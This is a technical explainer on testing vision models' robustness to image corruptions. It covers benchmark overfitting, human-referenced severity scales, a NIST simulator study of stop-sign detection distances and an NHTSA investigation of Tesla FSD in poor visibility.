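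Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, as was fog with AutoAugment, where distance did not predict error. The frequency account had also failed to explain fog, and it seems nobody had a good theory of it.

Next they built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"). From 30 new corruptions they picked the ten least similar to ImageNet-C and set the severities so that both benchmarks were about equally hard for a ResNet-50 with standard training. Without that step, a drop in performance on the new benchmark might only mean that it was harder.

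| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over standard on C | Gain on C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian (which adds noise in square patches) and AugMix (which blends several simple operations) perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder for good models.

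Results on the second benchmark also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would perform about the same as standard training. Hendrycks and Dietterich had tried to prevent methods from being tuned to the test by supplying four extra corruptions for development, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Mintun and colleagues point out that these are too similar to the original 15 to serve that purpose.

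Yang and colleagues' 2026 figures suggest that the problem remains. Their method strengthens the parts of a network whose outputs change little when an image is corrupted. They report both scores for ten networks and training methods. The method improved the mCE on ImageNet-C for all ten, but on ImageNet-C̄ it improved six and slightly worsened four. With AugMix, for example, the score improved from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but worsened from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C̄.

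The modern training recipe for ResNet-50 is more encouraging. It lowered mCE by about 10 points on ImageNet-C and by 13 on ImageNet-C̄, so the improvement can't have come from training augmentations that resemble the original 15 corruptions.

How much this matters depends on what the profile is for. If a camera will face fog and its model has trained on realistic fog, a small drop in fog is a real strength. But a low average error over 15 corruptions should not be treated as evidence of how the model will handle a sixteenth. Mintun and colleagues compare this to testing an ordinary machine learning model on only 15 examples that resemble its training data, a result no one would trust. An engineer can check for this problem by asking which augmentations the developer used and testing the model on a few corruptions unlike any of them.

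### Hard images or fragile models?

All of these figures are averages over images, but robustness can vary from image to image. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, measured it for each image separately. They made variants of each image by randomly rotating it by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels in each direction. They define an image's neighbour accuracy as the share of these variants, plus the original, that the model classifies correctly. If a model gets the original and four of five variants right, the neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

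Three types of convolutional network were trained separately on each of three sets of small images. On CIFAR-10, 42% of test images had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, and 20% had one below 0.5. Rotating one photograph of a bird did not change its predicted label at any angle shown, but rotating another changed the label to aeroplane, cat and dog at different angles.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the same images were weak for different networks. Neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two networks for 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, 76% in Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 81% in SVHN (house numbers). They infer that much of an image's robustness doesn't depend on the network.

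The inference is plausible, but the numbers overstate the evidence for it. Many images count as agreement because both networks classify them correctly in nearly every position. On CIFAR-10, where weak images are common, 40% fall outside the 0.2 margin. The three networks were also all convolutional and trained on the same images, so their agreement may come from a gap in the training data, such as too few birds seen from below, rather than from anything intrinsic to the photograph.

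Weak images do have something in common inside the network. In the second-to-last layer, they tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where a small push is enough to change the answer. Their variants also scatter over several wrong classes. Zhong and colleagues use this to flag weak images without knowing the right answer. They make 15 variants, collect the model's answers, and compute

λ = Σ pᵢ²

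where pᵢ is the share of answers naming class i. If all the answers agree, λ is 1. If two of five say A and three say B, it is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Images with a low λ are suspect. With weakness defined as a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, the method had an average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 96.5%. It can't catch an image that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, because the answers then agree perfectly.

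Rotating tiny images is a narrow basis for a general claim, and Zhong and colleagues also added simulated rain and fog to images from a driving simulator. Of the images that one steering model handled correctly, 45.8% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75. The λ method doesn't work here because steering angles are continuous, so two are almost never identical. The researchers instead flagged images using a small second network that takes the steering model's internal features as input, with F1 scores from 42% to 79% on three steering models.

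In a sweep, the test images deserve as much scrutiny as the list of corruptions, because two teams testing the same model with the same fog can measure different drops in accuracy if one team's photographs include more borderline cases. Within one dataset, a tester can sort the failures by image to see whether the model fails on the same photographs under fog and rotation. If it does, more training examples of those subjects may help with both.

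## Comparing severities through human performance

Severity levels for different perturbations have no common unit, whether they are ImageNet-C's five levels or a driving simulator's percentages for rain and fog. If a model loses more accuracy to blur at level 3 than to fog at level 3, the reason may be that the tester chose stronger settings for blur. Testers could put perturbations on a common scale by measuring how much each one affects human performance, or how far it moves an image towards a different class.

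### From a safety requirement to a scale

The approach based on human performance began as a way of writing safety requirements. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so a complete specification for a pedestrian detector is impossible. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) instead proposed a minimum requirement that the detector cope with any change that doesn't affect human perception. Some outputs should stay the same and others should follow the change. If a pedestrian moves to the left of the picture, the box around them should move too, but the label should not change.

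Their demonstration used noise that people supposedly cannot see. For one street photograph, a visibility formula gave a limit of 0.067 for the noise variance. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 misclassified a sign as a traffic light. But the formula's limit looks far too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of about 0.26, or about a quarter of the brightness range, which almost anyone would notice.

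Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed about 2,000 participants photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. The researchers sorted the altered photographs by how much they had visibly changed and looked for the point at which human accuracy first dropped significantly. They require that the model's accuracy not drop before that point either. A second requirement applies the same idea to the consistency of the answers, which can be checked in a model without labels.

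Sorting the photographs takes a measure of visible change that works for different corruptions. A corruption's own setting won't do even within one type, because the same increase in brightness can wash out a bright photograph and reveal detail in a dark one. Hu and colleagues used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's information a viewer could still extract from the altered copy. It compares the two images at several scales of detail, treats the corruption as a mixture of fading and added noise, and models the human visual system as a further source of noise. Apart from a special case for invisible changes, the visible change is

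Δᵥ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

so 0 means no loss of quality and 1 means that all the visual information has gone. In one example, three increasing amounts of frost on a photograph have values of 0.005, 0.71 and 0.96.

The same amount of visible change affects human accuracy differently depending on the corruption. People's accuracy at spotting cars held steady up to a Δᵥ of 0.98 under defocus blur, 0.91 under Gaussian noise and 0.84 under frost, but only 0.48 under random colour changes. At a Δᵥ of 0.7, colour changes therefore reduce human accuracy, while blur does not. The limits also depend on the images. On the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression, compared with 0.94 for JPEG compression on ImageNet photographs. Δᵥ puts the corruptions on one scale, but a fair comparison also requires the human results at each point on it.

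None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test is hard to pass. It adds 1.645 standard deviations to a model's estimated loss and requires a total of zero or less. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's estimated loss was 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives a total of about 1.45 points. With that standard deviation, even a model with no loss would usually fail, because its estimate would have to be about a point below zero. The change in the models' ranking is more informative. On JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images, the network that ranked first of seven on the standard benchmark ranked fifth over the range of compression that people tolerate.

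### Putting models and people on the same curve

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, turned the requirement into a graded comparison covering 14 corruptions. For each one they drew random images and random settings, computed Δᵥ for every altered image, and sorted the images into 40 narrow bands. They then fitted a smooth, never-rising curve s(v) to the accuracy in each band. The model's score is the area under that curve,

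R = ∫₀¹ s(v) dv

which is its average accuracy if all amounts of visible change are equally common.

The same procedure gives a curve for people. Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals. The researchers converted the models' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories.

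Two indices compare the curves. Let Aₕ and Aₘ be the areas under the human and model curves. Let L be the area between the curves wherever people are ahead, and W the area wherever the model is ahead. Then

Human-relative index = 1 − L / Aₕ

Superiority index = W / Aₘ

Suppose people are 90% accurate up to a Δᵥ of 0.8 and 30% accurate beyond it, while a model is 70% and then 40% accurate. The areas under the accuracy curves are 0.78 for people and 0.64 for the model. People's accuracy is higher by 0.2 over the first four fifths of the range, so L is 0.16 and the human-relative index is 1 − 0.16/0.78, or about 0.79. The model's accuracy is higher by 0.1 over the last fifth, so its superiority index is 0.02/0.64, or about 0.03. Subtracting one area from the other would let the model's higher accuracy on nearly unreadable images offset some of its lower accuracy on clearer ones.

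ImageNet-C's levels are uneven when measured with Δᵥ. Its brightness images cover 59% of the range of visible change, while its glass blur and motion blur images cover only 33%. Nearly all its Gaussian noise images have a Δᵥ above 0.5, and none of its defocus blur images has one above 0.8. The new test images cover between 59% and 100% of the range, depending on the corruption.

The choice of severity scale can change a sensitivity profile. On ImageNet-C, glass blur is harder than frost for ResNet-50, with an error of 74% against 62%. Over the full range of visible change, frost is harder: ResNet-50 averages 42.9% accuracy under frost and 46.8% under glass blur. People do about equally well on both (81% and 82%, calculated from the published indices), so the model's human-relative index is also lower for frost, at 0.52 against 0.57. The scale may not account for the whole reversal, since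 the two tests also use different categories, but a ranking of the two based on ImageNet-C is worth rechecking.

Across all 21 models, Shen and colleagues found the largest remaining gap between models and people for blur. Blur is not necessarily the largest gap for an individual model, as ResNet-50's result for frost shows. Under Gaussian noise, no model matched people's accuracy over the whole range, but three were more accurate than people once Δᵥ passed 0.85. Those three also matched or beat people on consistency.

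People's performance curves for Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were their curves for five kinds of blur, not including motion blur. A tester could therefore reuse the human data from one type of noise for another, which would save a good deal of money. But in heavily corrupted images, the models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, so a tester still has to run the model on each type.

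VIF suits corruptions that fade an image or add something like noise to it, but not geometric changes, so the method can't put rotation on this scale. Fog and snow were not among the 14 corruptions either.

### Measuring how close a change comes to another class

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) measure the size of a change without using human participants. Their measure, projected displacement, is meant to stay small for changes that keep the correct label, however many pixels they alter, and to grow for changes that lead to a different label. They call its value for a given change the threat.

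The definition starts from an image x and a direction u, a pattern of pixel changes with length 1. The direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it turns x into an image with a different correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the point where the label first changes. For a change c, which turns x into x + c, the dot product c · u gives the distance that c moves the image along u. The threat is the largest fraction of the distance to the boundary that c covers in any unsafe direction:

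Threat(x, c) = max over unsafe u of max(c · u, 0) / g(x, u)

Under this exact definition, Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every change that alters the correct label has a threat above 1. A change that preserves the label can also have a threat above 1.

Nobody knows where the true boundaries between classes of photographs lie, so in practice the researchers use training images. They pick 50 varied examples from each class. Each example z from a different class than x gives one unsafe direction, the straight line from x to z, and they assume that the boundary is halfway along it. The threat then becomes

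Threat(x, c) = max over z of 2 c · (z − x) / ‖z − x‖²

or zero if every value is negative. For ImageNet, this means checking 49,950 directions per image.

We can apply the formula to the earlier two-pixel classifier, which detects whether the left pixel is brighter than the right. Let the image be x = (0.7, 0.3) and the single example from the other class be z = (0.3, 0.7). Lowering the contrast by c = (−0.2, 0.2) turns the image uniform grey and gives a threat of 2 × 0.16 / 0.32 = 1. Raising the brightness by (0.2, 0.2) or the contrast by (0.2, −0.2) gives a threat of 0. All three changes move each pixel by 0.2, so the threat depends on the direction of the change. It also depends on x, so the same change can have a different threat for another image.

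To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 corruptions at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For unsafe changes they took the difference between two photographs with different labels, which turns one into the other. They also computed the largest change to any pixel and DreamSim, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people. These are the values for one photograph of a lionfish, with all corruptions at severity 5:

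| Change | Largest pixel change | Threat | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into a different class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Frost | 0.58 | 2.31 | 0.44 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Gaussian noise produces almost as large a maximum pixel change as swapping the lionfish for something else, but its threat is less than a sixth as large. Across the 5,000 photographs, a limit on either the threat or DreamSim could exclude the unsafe changes while allowing most of the corruptions, but a limit on pixel change could not. Unlike DreamSim, the threat requires no pretrained network or human judgements.

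Weather is the exception, because brightness, fog, frost and snow all count as high-threat changes to the lionfish under the limit of 1 that Muthukumar and colleagues use. They explain that severe weather and digital corruptions remove most of the signal from a picture. The formula may also be part of the reason. Suppose the two-pixel example had a second image from the other class, the brighter (0.4, 0.8). Raising the brightness would then have a threat of about 0.24, even though it doesn't change which pixel is brighter. Snow likewise makes a photograph paler, which moves it towards pale photographs of other things. Random noise points in no particular direction, so it gets a low threat almost regardless of whether the object is still recognisable.

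This makes the threat a poor severity scale for an outdoor camera. Muthukumar and colleagues describe weather as uniformly harder than shot or Gaussian noise at the same level, yet ResNet-50 loses more accuracy to those noises than to snow, frost or fog. They also state that they did not design the threat to order two changes that both preserve the label, which a sensitivity profile has to do. The threat is better suited to deciding where a severity scale should stop, though a person should still check the weather images.

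Testers can improve the threat formula by marking which pixels belong to the object, so that it ignores the rest. In one example, this lowered the threat score for a change to the background alone from 1.4 to 0, and raised the score for a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Marking the object would help in tests that replace the background.

The researchers also used the threat to restrict adversarial attacks on six networks. Accuracy rose for all six, and the best network went from 25% to 32%. The researchers take this as a sign that the restriction removes unsafe changes, but any restriction on the attacker can only raise accuracy or leave it the same.

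### When people are a poor yardstick

A thermal camera can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road where a driver sees nothing, but a rule based on human sight would allow the camera to miss that pedestrian. The requirement for such a sensor has to come from the task, for example from the car's stopping distance. Hu and colleagues presented their rule in 2020 as part of a minimum, and it is most useful that way, because a model that fails where people succeed is clearly faulty, though matching human performance may not be enough.

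Human performance also depends on how one measures it. Participants in the Toronto experiments saw each image for 200 milliseconds, which the researchers chose to limit the brain's feedback processing and make the comparison with networks fairer. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark that also uses 16 categories, gave its 19 observers 2.5 seconds per image in a dark laboratory. Longer viewing, which drivers often have, would probably raise the human curve and might erase the models' lead in very noisy images.

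The number of people also matters. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses an older set of 85,120 answers from 90 people, or nearly 950 each. Shen and colleagues collected about 16 answers per person from a far larger group, which gives a better estimate of the average person but less control over participants' screens and attention.

### Weighting by how often a condition occurs

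Even a perfect scale of visibility would not measure how often each condition occurs. The area under Shen and colleagues' curve gives every amount of visible change the same weight, though they note that a system for the Arctic might put more weight on heavy snow. Hu and colleagues note that self-driving cars in the tropics might put less weight on snow. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, recommend that a test set reflect how likely each condition is in use.

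The following invented figures are for a car whose camera sometimes has frost on the lens and sometimes loses focus. The drops are in percentage points, and the hours are per 1,000 hours of driving.

| Visible change | Drop, frost | Drop, blur | Hours with frost | Hours with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 2 | 3 | 60 | 10 |
| Moderate | 10 | 15 | 30 | 6 |
| Heavy | 30 | 36 | 10 | 4 |

At equal visibility, blur is harder at every level, with a mean drop of 18 points against 14 for frost. To find the cost over all driving, multiply each drop by the share of time the car spends in that condition, p(k, v), and add up the results:

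Expected loss(k) = Σ p(k, v) × Drop(k, v)

For frost this is (60 × 2 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 30) / 1,000 = 0.72 points. For blur it is (10 × 3 + 6 × 15 + 4 × 36) / 1,000 = 0.26 points. Frost now lowers accuracy almost three times as much as blur, although the model handles frost better.

Both rankings are correct, but they suit different decisions. An engineer with time to fix one problem would prevent more errors by working on frost. An engineer writing a rule for when the car should pull over needs the unweighted drops, because a passenger in a car with a badly blurred camera is no safer because the fault is rare. If errors in one condition are more dangerous than in another, the sum should also weight errors by harm.

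The hours for each condition are often guesses, so it helps to work out how wrong they would have to be to change the ranking. Blur would need to be about 2.7 times as common as estimated to reduce overall performance as much as frost does. When the likelihoods are uncertain, Brown and colleagues suggest also reporting performance separately for each condition, which lets another team weight the results by the weather on its own roads.

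## The NIST stop-sign study: weather, light and occlusion

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how far a car was from a stop sign when it recognised the sign. They measured distance because a test of accuracy would count recognition from five metres away as correct, even though the car would be too close to stop in time. They did the work at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using the driving simulator CARLA. The simulated car approached the sign at a steady 30 mph, and the researchers varied the weather, the light and the objects around the sign.

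Five object detectors processed the images from the car's front camera, marking the objects in each image and giving each object a confidence between 0 and 1. Two were recent versions of YOLO, a fast detector for live video. The other three (DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR) use transformers, the type of network behind most language models. All five were trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs.

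The first set of runs varied five weather parameters, each at three levels:

| Parameter | Levels | What it changes in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0%, 33%, 67% | Brightness |
| Precipitation | 0%, 33%, 67% | Rain, puddles and drops on the camera |
| Fog density | 0%, 33%, 67% | How far the camera can see |
| Sun azimuth | 0°, 120°, 240° | Compass direction of the sun, and so glare and shadows |
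| Sun altitude | −10°, 23°, 57° | Time of day and brightness |

Combining the levels in every possible way gives 3⁵ = 243 weather conditions. The researchers ran each condition with four versions of the scene, for a total of 972 runs: a clear view of the sign, an ambulance hiding a little of it, an ambulance hiding more of it, and a third obstacle that they call high occlusion. (Some text copies of the paper print 9726 because a footnote mark has merged with the number.) The third obstacle appears to be a fire truck parked behind the sign, where it camouflages the sign but doesn't cover it, so the four versions don't form a scale from mild to severe.

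A sweep that changed one weather parameter at a time from a clear day would need only 11 kinds of weather, or 44 runs. The full grid also shows whether fog's effect changes at night or in rain, and it averages the results for each fog level over 324 runs. But a sixth parameter would triple the number of runs, and testing five levels per parameter instead of three would take 12,500. Vassilev and colleagues call this growth a fundamental limitation of their design, because it kept them from testing more factors or finer steps.

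A second set of 1,056 runs used the simulator's full range, up to 100% fog and rain, and added more obstacles. Some were natural, such as trees, bushes, poles and pedestrians. Others were graffiti and patches intended to fool a detector, and their results belong in a separate profile.

### From confidence to stopping distance

A car keeps moving while the driver or computer reacts, and then moves further while it brakes. For a speed s in kilometres per hour, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f between tyre and road, the paper uses

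Stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At 30 mph (48.29 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, the car covers 13.4 m before the brakes come on. On dry asphalt, with f = 0.75, braking takes another 12.4 m, for a total of 25.84 m. On wet asphalt, with f = 0.25, the braking distance triples to 37.3 m and the total is 50.72 m.

The pass criterion uses 25.55 m rather than 25.84 m. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but most of the distances it reports for simulated runs end in .55 and are 3 m apart, so 25.55 m was probably the closest distance to 25.84 m at which the researchers took a reading.

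At each distance, the NIST study sets any confidence below 0.20 to zero and then averages the confidences of the five detectors. A run passes if this mean reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign and stays at or above 0.75 from then on. The study includes the second condition because a car might stop braking if it no longer detects a sign it detected earlier.

This is a demanding test. A run can pass only if all five detectors detect the sign, or if four do with an average confidence of about 0.94 or higher. If two miss it, the mean can't exceed 0.6. A car that relied on the best of the five might pass many runs that the group fails. Vassilev and colleagues chose 0.75 partly because other researchers commonly use thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80, and they don't offer it as a general safety standard.

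### Which conditions delayed recognition

On a clear day with nothing near the sign, the ensemble passed easily. A "significant portion" of the other runs passed, but the paper gives no count, so the overall failure rate is unknown.

Fog density and sun altitude mattered most among the weather parameters. YOLOv8's confidence fell as fog density rose from 0% to 67%, whichever obstacle was present, and its results varied most in the thickest fog with the sun at −10°. A sun at −10° is below the horizon, so "low sun" in this first set mostly means night, not glare. The ranking is based on graphs and heat maps for YOLOv8 and a statement that the other detectors showed similar trends. There is no table of average losses for each parameter, so a reader can't tell how much more fog mattered than rain.

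Vassilev and colleagues describe eight simulated runs in detail:

| Experiment | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence is finally high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear day, ambulance | About 0 | Just under 13.55 m |
| 325 | 67% rain at night, ambulance | About 0 | About 12.55 m |
| 330 | 67% rain and 33% cloud by day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | 67% cloud, 33% rain, 33% fog at night, ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
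| 156 | 100% cloud and rain, 57% fog, sun at 10°, tree | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| 438 | Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| 690 | No cloud, rain or fog, sun at −10°, altered sign | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| 842 | 71% fog, sun at 10°, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In Experiment 117, the car travels nearly all of the remaining 13.5 m during its one-second reaction time, so it reaches the sign at almost full speed just as the brakes come on. In Experiment 325, it passes the sign before it starts braking. The mean confidence in that run rises to 0.68 at 16.55 m, falls to 0.55 at 13.55 m and only then crosses the threshold.

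The ambulance evidently causes most of the difficulty in Experiment 689, which the paper presents as a case of several difficulties compounding one another. On a clear day, the same ambulance had already reduced confidence to about zero at the stopping line. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness delayed recognition by only about two more metres, or 0.15 seconds. Bad weather can't lower confidence that is already at zero. The full grid must include a run with the same weather and a clear view of the sign, which would have been a better guide to the effect of the weather.

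It is also unclear to what extent Experiment 117 shows a weakness in the detectors. If the ambulance hides most of the sign from 25 m away, a person might miss it too. Unlike the work by Hu and Shen's group, the study has no human results for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would also find the sign hard to see.

Experiments 438 and 690 both use a sign with changed colour, contrast and texture. The sun is high in the sky in Experiment 438, while in Experiment 690, according to the paper, it is straight ahead and causes severe glare. Mean confidence at the stopping line is 0.40 in both, and both settle at about 8 m, so the altered sign accounts for most of the poor performance. These results give little support to the paper's claim, for which it cites Experiment 690, that small changes in the sun's height can have profound effects. It is also doubtful that Experiment 690 had any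 glare, because its setting of −10° puts the sun below the horizon, and the paper treats the same setting as night in Experiments 325 and 689.

Experiment 842 is better evidence for the importance of fog and light. With similar alterations to the sign, thick fog and a sun at 10° lowered the confidence at the stopping line from 0.40 to 0.02. Both conditions changed at once, so this comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to fog.

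### When all the models miss the sign

Vassilev and colleagues don't use only the mean. They treat the standard deviation of the five confidences, a measure of how much the detectors disagree, as their estimate of sensitivity, with a larger value meaning worse performance. The following invented confidences show how that can go wrong as fog thickens:

| Fog | Confidences of the five detectors | Mean | Standard deviation |
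|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Dense | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detectors disagree most in moderate fog and not at all in dense fog, when they all miss the sign. A ranking by standard deviation would therefore rank dense fog the same as no fog.

In Experiment 438, the mean confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 between 34.55 m and 31.55 m from the sign, while the standard deviation narrowed because the detectors' scores were all low. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a low standard deviation together with a low mean indicates a failure of the whole system. But their heat maps plot only the standard deviation, so a condition in which all five detectors reliably failed could look mild. They also used the standard deviation to choose which weather to study more closely in the second set.

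The maps in the paper also show values for YOLOv8 alone. Disagreement requires at least two models, so these values presumably describe how much YOLOv8's confidence varied between runs that shared two settings. The paper uses the same name for this variation and for disagreement between models, although they are different quantities.

In a simulator sweep, the sign's exact position is known, so there is little reason to rank conditions by disagreement. The distance at which the mean passes 0.75 is easier to interpret and never makes a shared failure look like a success. Disagreement is more useful on the road because it can be measured without the correct answers. If three detectors report a stop sign and two don't, the car can slow down without first determining which are right. But when all five miss a sign, their output looks the same as it does on a road with no sign. Detectors trained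 on the same photographs are more likely to miss the same signs, so adding a radar would probably help more than adding a sixth camera model.

### The stopping line in rain

Every simulated run, including those in heavy rain, uses the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 m. By the paper's figures, the stopping distance on wet asphalt is 50.72 m, almost twice as long. The runs described in detail fail even at the dry-road distance, so using the wet one would not change their results, but some of the rainy runs that passed may have been unsafe. Checking this might require new simulations, because the farthest reading the paper quotes is at 43.55 m.

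The fixed line also affects the ranking of fog and rain. Suppose that the detectors become confident at 24 m in fog on a dry road and at 40 m in rain. Fog looks much the harder of the two for perception, but the car overshoots the sign by about 2 m in fog and by almost 11 m in rain. What matters for safety is the margin,

Margin = distance at which the car recognises the sign − stopping distance

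and rain reduces the margin from both sides. A fair comparison would calculate the stopping distance separately for each road surface.

It is uncertain how far rain lengthens the stopping distance, because the paper gives a friction range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. At 0.6 the car needs 29 m to stop, about 3 m more than on a dry road, and at 0.1 it needs 107 m. A tester could reasonably report the margin for several friction values instead of one.

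The weather ranking also depends on the levels chosen, because CARLA's percentages for fog and rain aren't on a common scale. The sun's altitude ranges from well above the horizon to below it, so its effect includes the full difference between day and night. If its lowest level had been 10° instead of −10°, it might have ranked lower.

CARLA's images are not photorealistic, and its weather effects are especially simplified, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge. Its camera also produces sharp images at any speed, while a real camera's images blur as the car goes faster. It is hard to predict whether these differences make detectors look better or worse than they would on real roads, because the missing blur makes the task easier, but detectors trained on photographs may do worse on artificial images.

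### Two runs with a real car

To check the simulations, the researchers drove a test car towards a real stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. The detectors used only the camera, though the car also carried radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

In a run at 10 mph, where the stopping distance is about 6 m, the mean confidence passed the 0.75 threshold at 28 m and stayed high until about 12 m. At 10 m it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered by 7 m. Vassilev and colleagues class this as unsafe because the confidence didn't persist. However, a car that kept track of the sign over time could have tolerated a gap of a few metres, and the confidence was back above the threshold before the car needed to brake. The human driver had also slowed to around 5 mph, which shortens the stopping distance to less than 3 m.

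The run at 25 mph is more worrying because the mean confidence stayed near zero until the car was closer to the sign than its stopping distance of 19 to 20 m, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. Until the car passed its stopping distance, the standard deviation was also close to zero because all five detectors had missed the sign. The shared failure that makes disagreement between detectors unreliable therefore also occurs outside the simulator.

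Two runs can't confirm that the simulations accurately reflect real-world perception, although Vassilev and colleagues conclude that they do. Neither run involved fog, rain or darkness, so they don't test the weather ranking, and the paper reports no comparison run with a clear view of the sign. The model recognized the sign 15 m later in the faster run, but the cause could be motion blur, the way the person was standing or chance. The runs do show that late recognition and sudden drops in confidence also happen with a real camera. Elsewhere, Vassilev and colleagues describe the validation more cautiously, as limited and qualitative.

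### Setting an operational design domain

An operational design domain is a statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as the weather, the light and the type of road. Vassilev and colleagues propose using results like theirs to draw its boundaries. They don't give a procedure, but their stopping formula suggests one. Solving it for speed gives the fastest that a car may travel if it recognises signs at a distance d:

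s = 125f × [ √( (r/3.6)² + 2d/(125f) ) − r/3.6 ]

With a reaction time of one second and the paper's two friction values, the limits are as follows:

| Distance at which the car recognises the sign | Maximum speed, dry road | Maximum speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 17 mph | 12 mph |
| 25 m | 29 mph | 20 mph |
| 40 m | 40 mph | 26 mph |

An engineer can turn each row of a sensitivity profile into a rule. If the detectors recognise signs at 40 m in light fog, a car on a wet road has to stay below 26 mph. If dense fog cuts the distance to 12 m, the limit falls to 12 mph, which is impractical on most roads, so it makes more sense to exclude dense fog from the operating conditions or add a sensor that works in it. The rule should use a distance that the system achieves in nearly all runs, because a rule based on the average would leave the car unable to stop in time in about half of them.

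The car must also be able to recognise fog to follow a rule about it. A real car can't apply the rule "No driving above 67% fog density", because the percentage is a setting in the CARLA simulator that no instrument on the road measures. A limit based on visibility in metres would work better, provided that the car can estimate visibility from its own sensors and that the simulator's fog levels have been matched to it.

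Stop signs are also convenient because they have a standard shape and colour and reflect headlights towards the driver. A domain based on them could miss weaknesses with other objects. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, reports that Elon Musk said Tesla limits its driverless taxi service after dark because pets are hard to see. A stop-sign sweep could not have revealed that problem, so the profile needs separate entries for the different things a car must avoid.

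### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has also examined reduced visibility in a long investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes using cameras alone while a human driver supervises. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of the crashes, a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

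On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes and six more recent incidents that might be related. Chakraborty notes in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026) that the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall. It had not announced one in the official documents up to August 2026.

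FSD has a separate system that should notice when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver, and NHTSA is concerned that it fails to do so. In the crashes the agency reviewed, that system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

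Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

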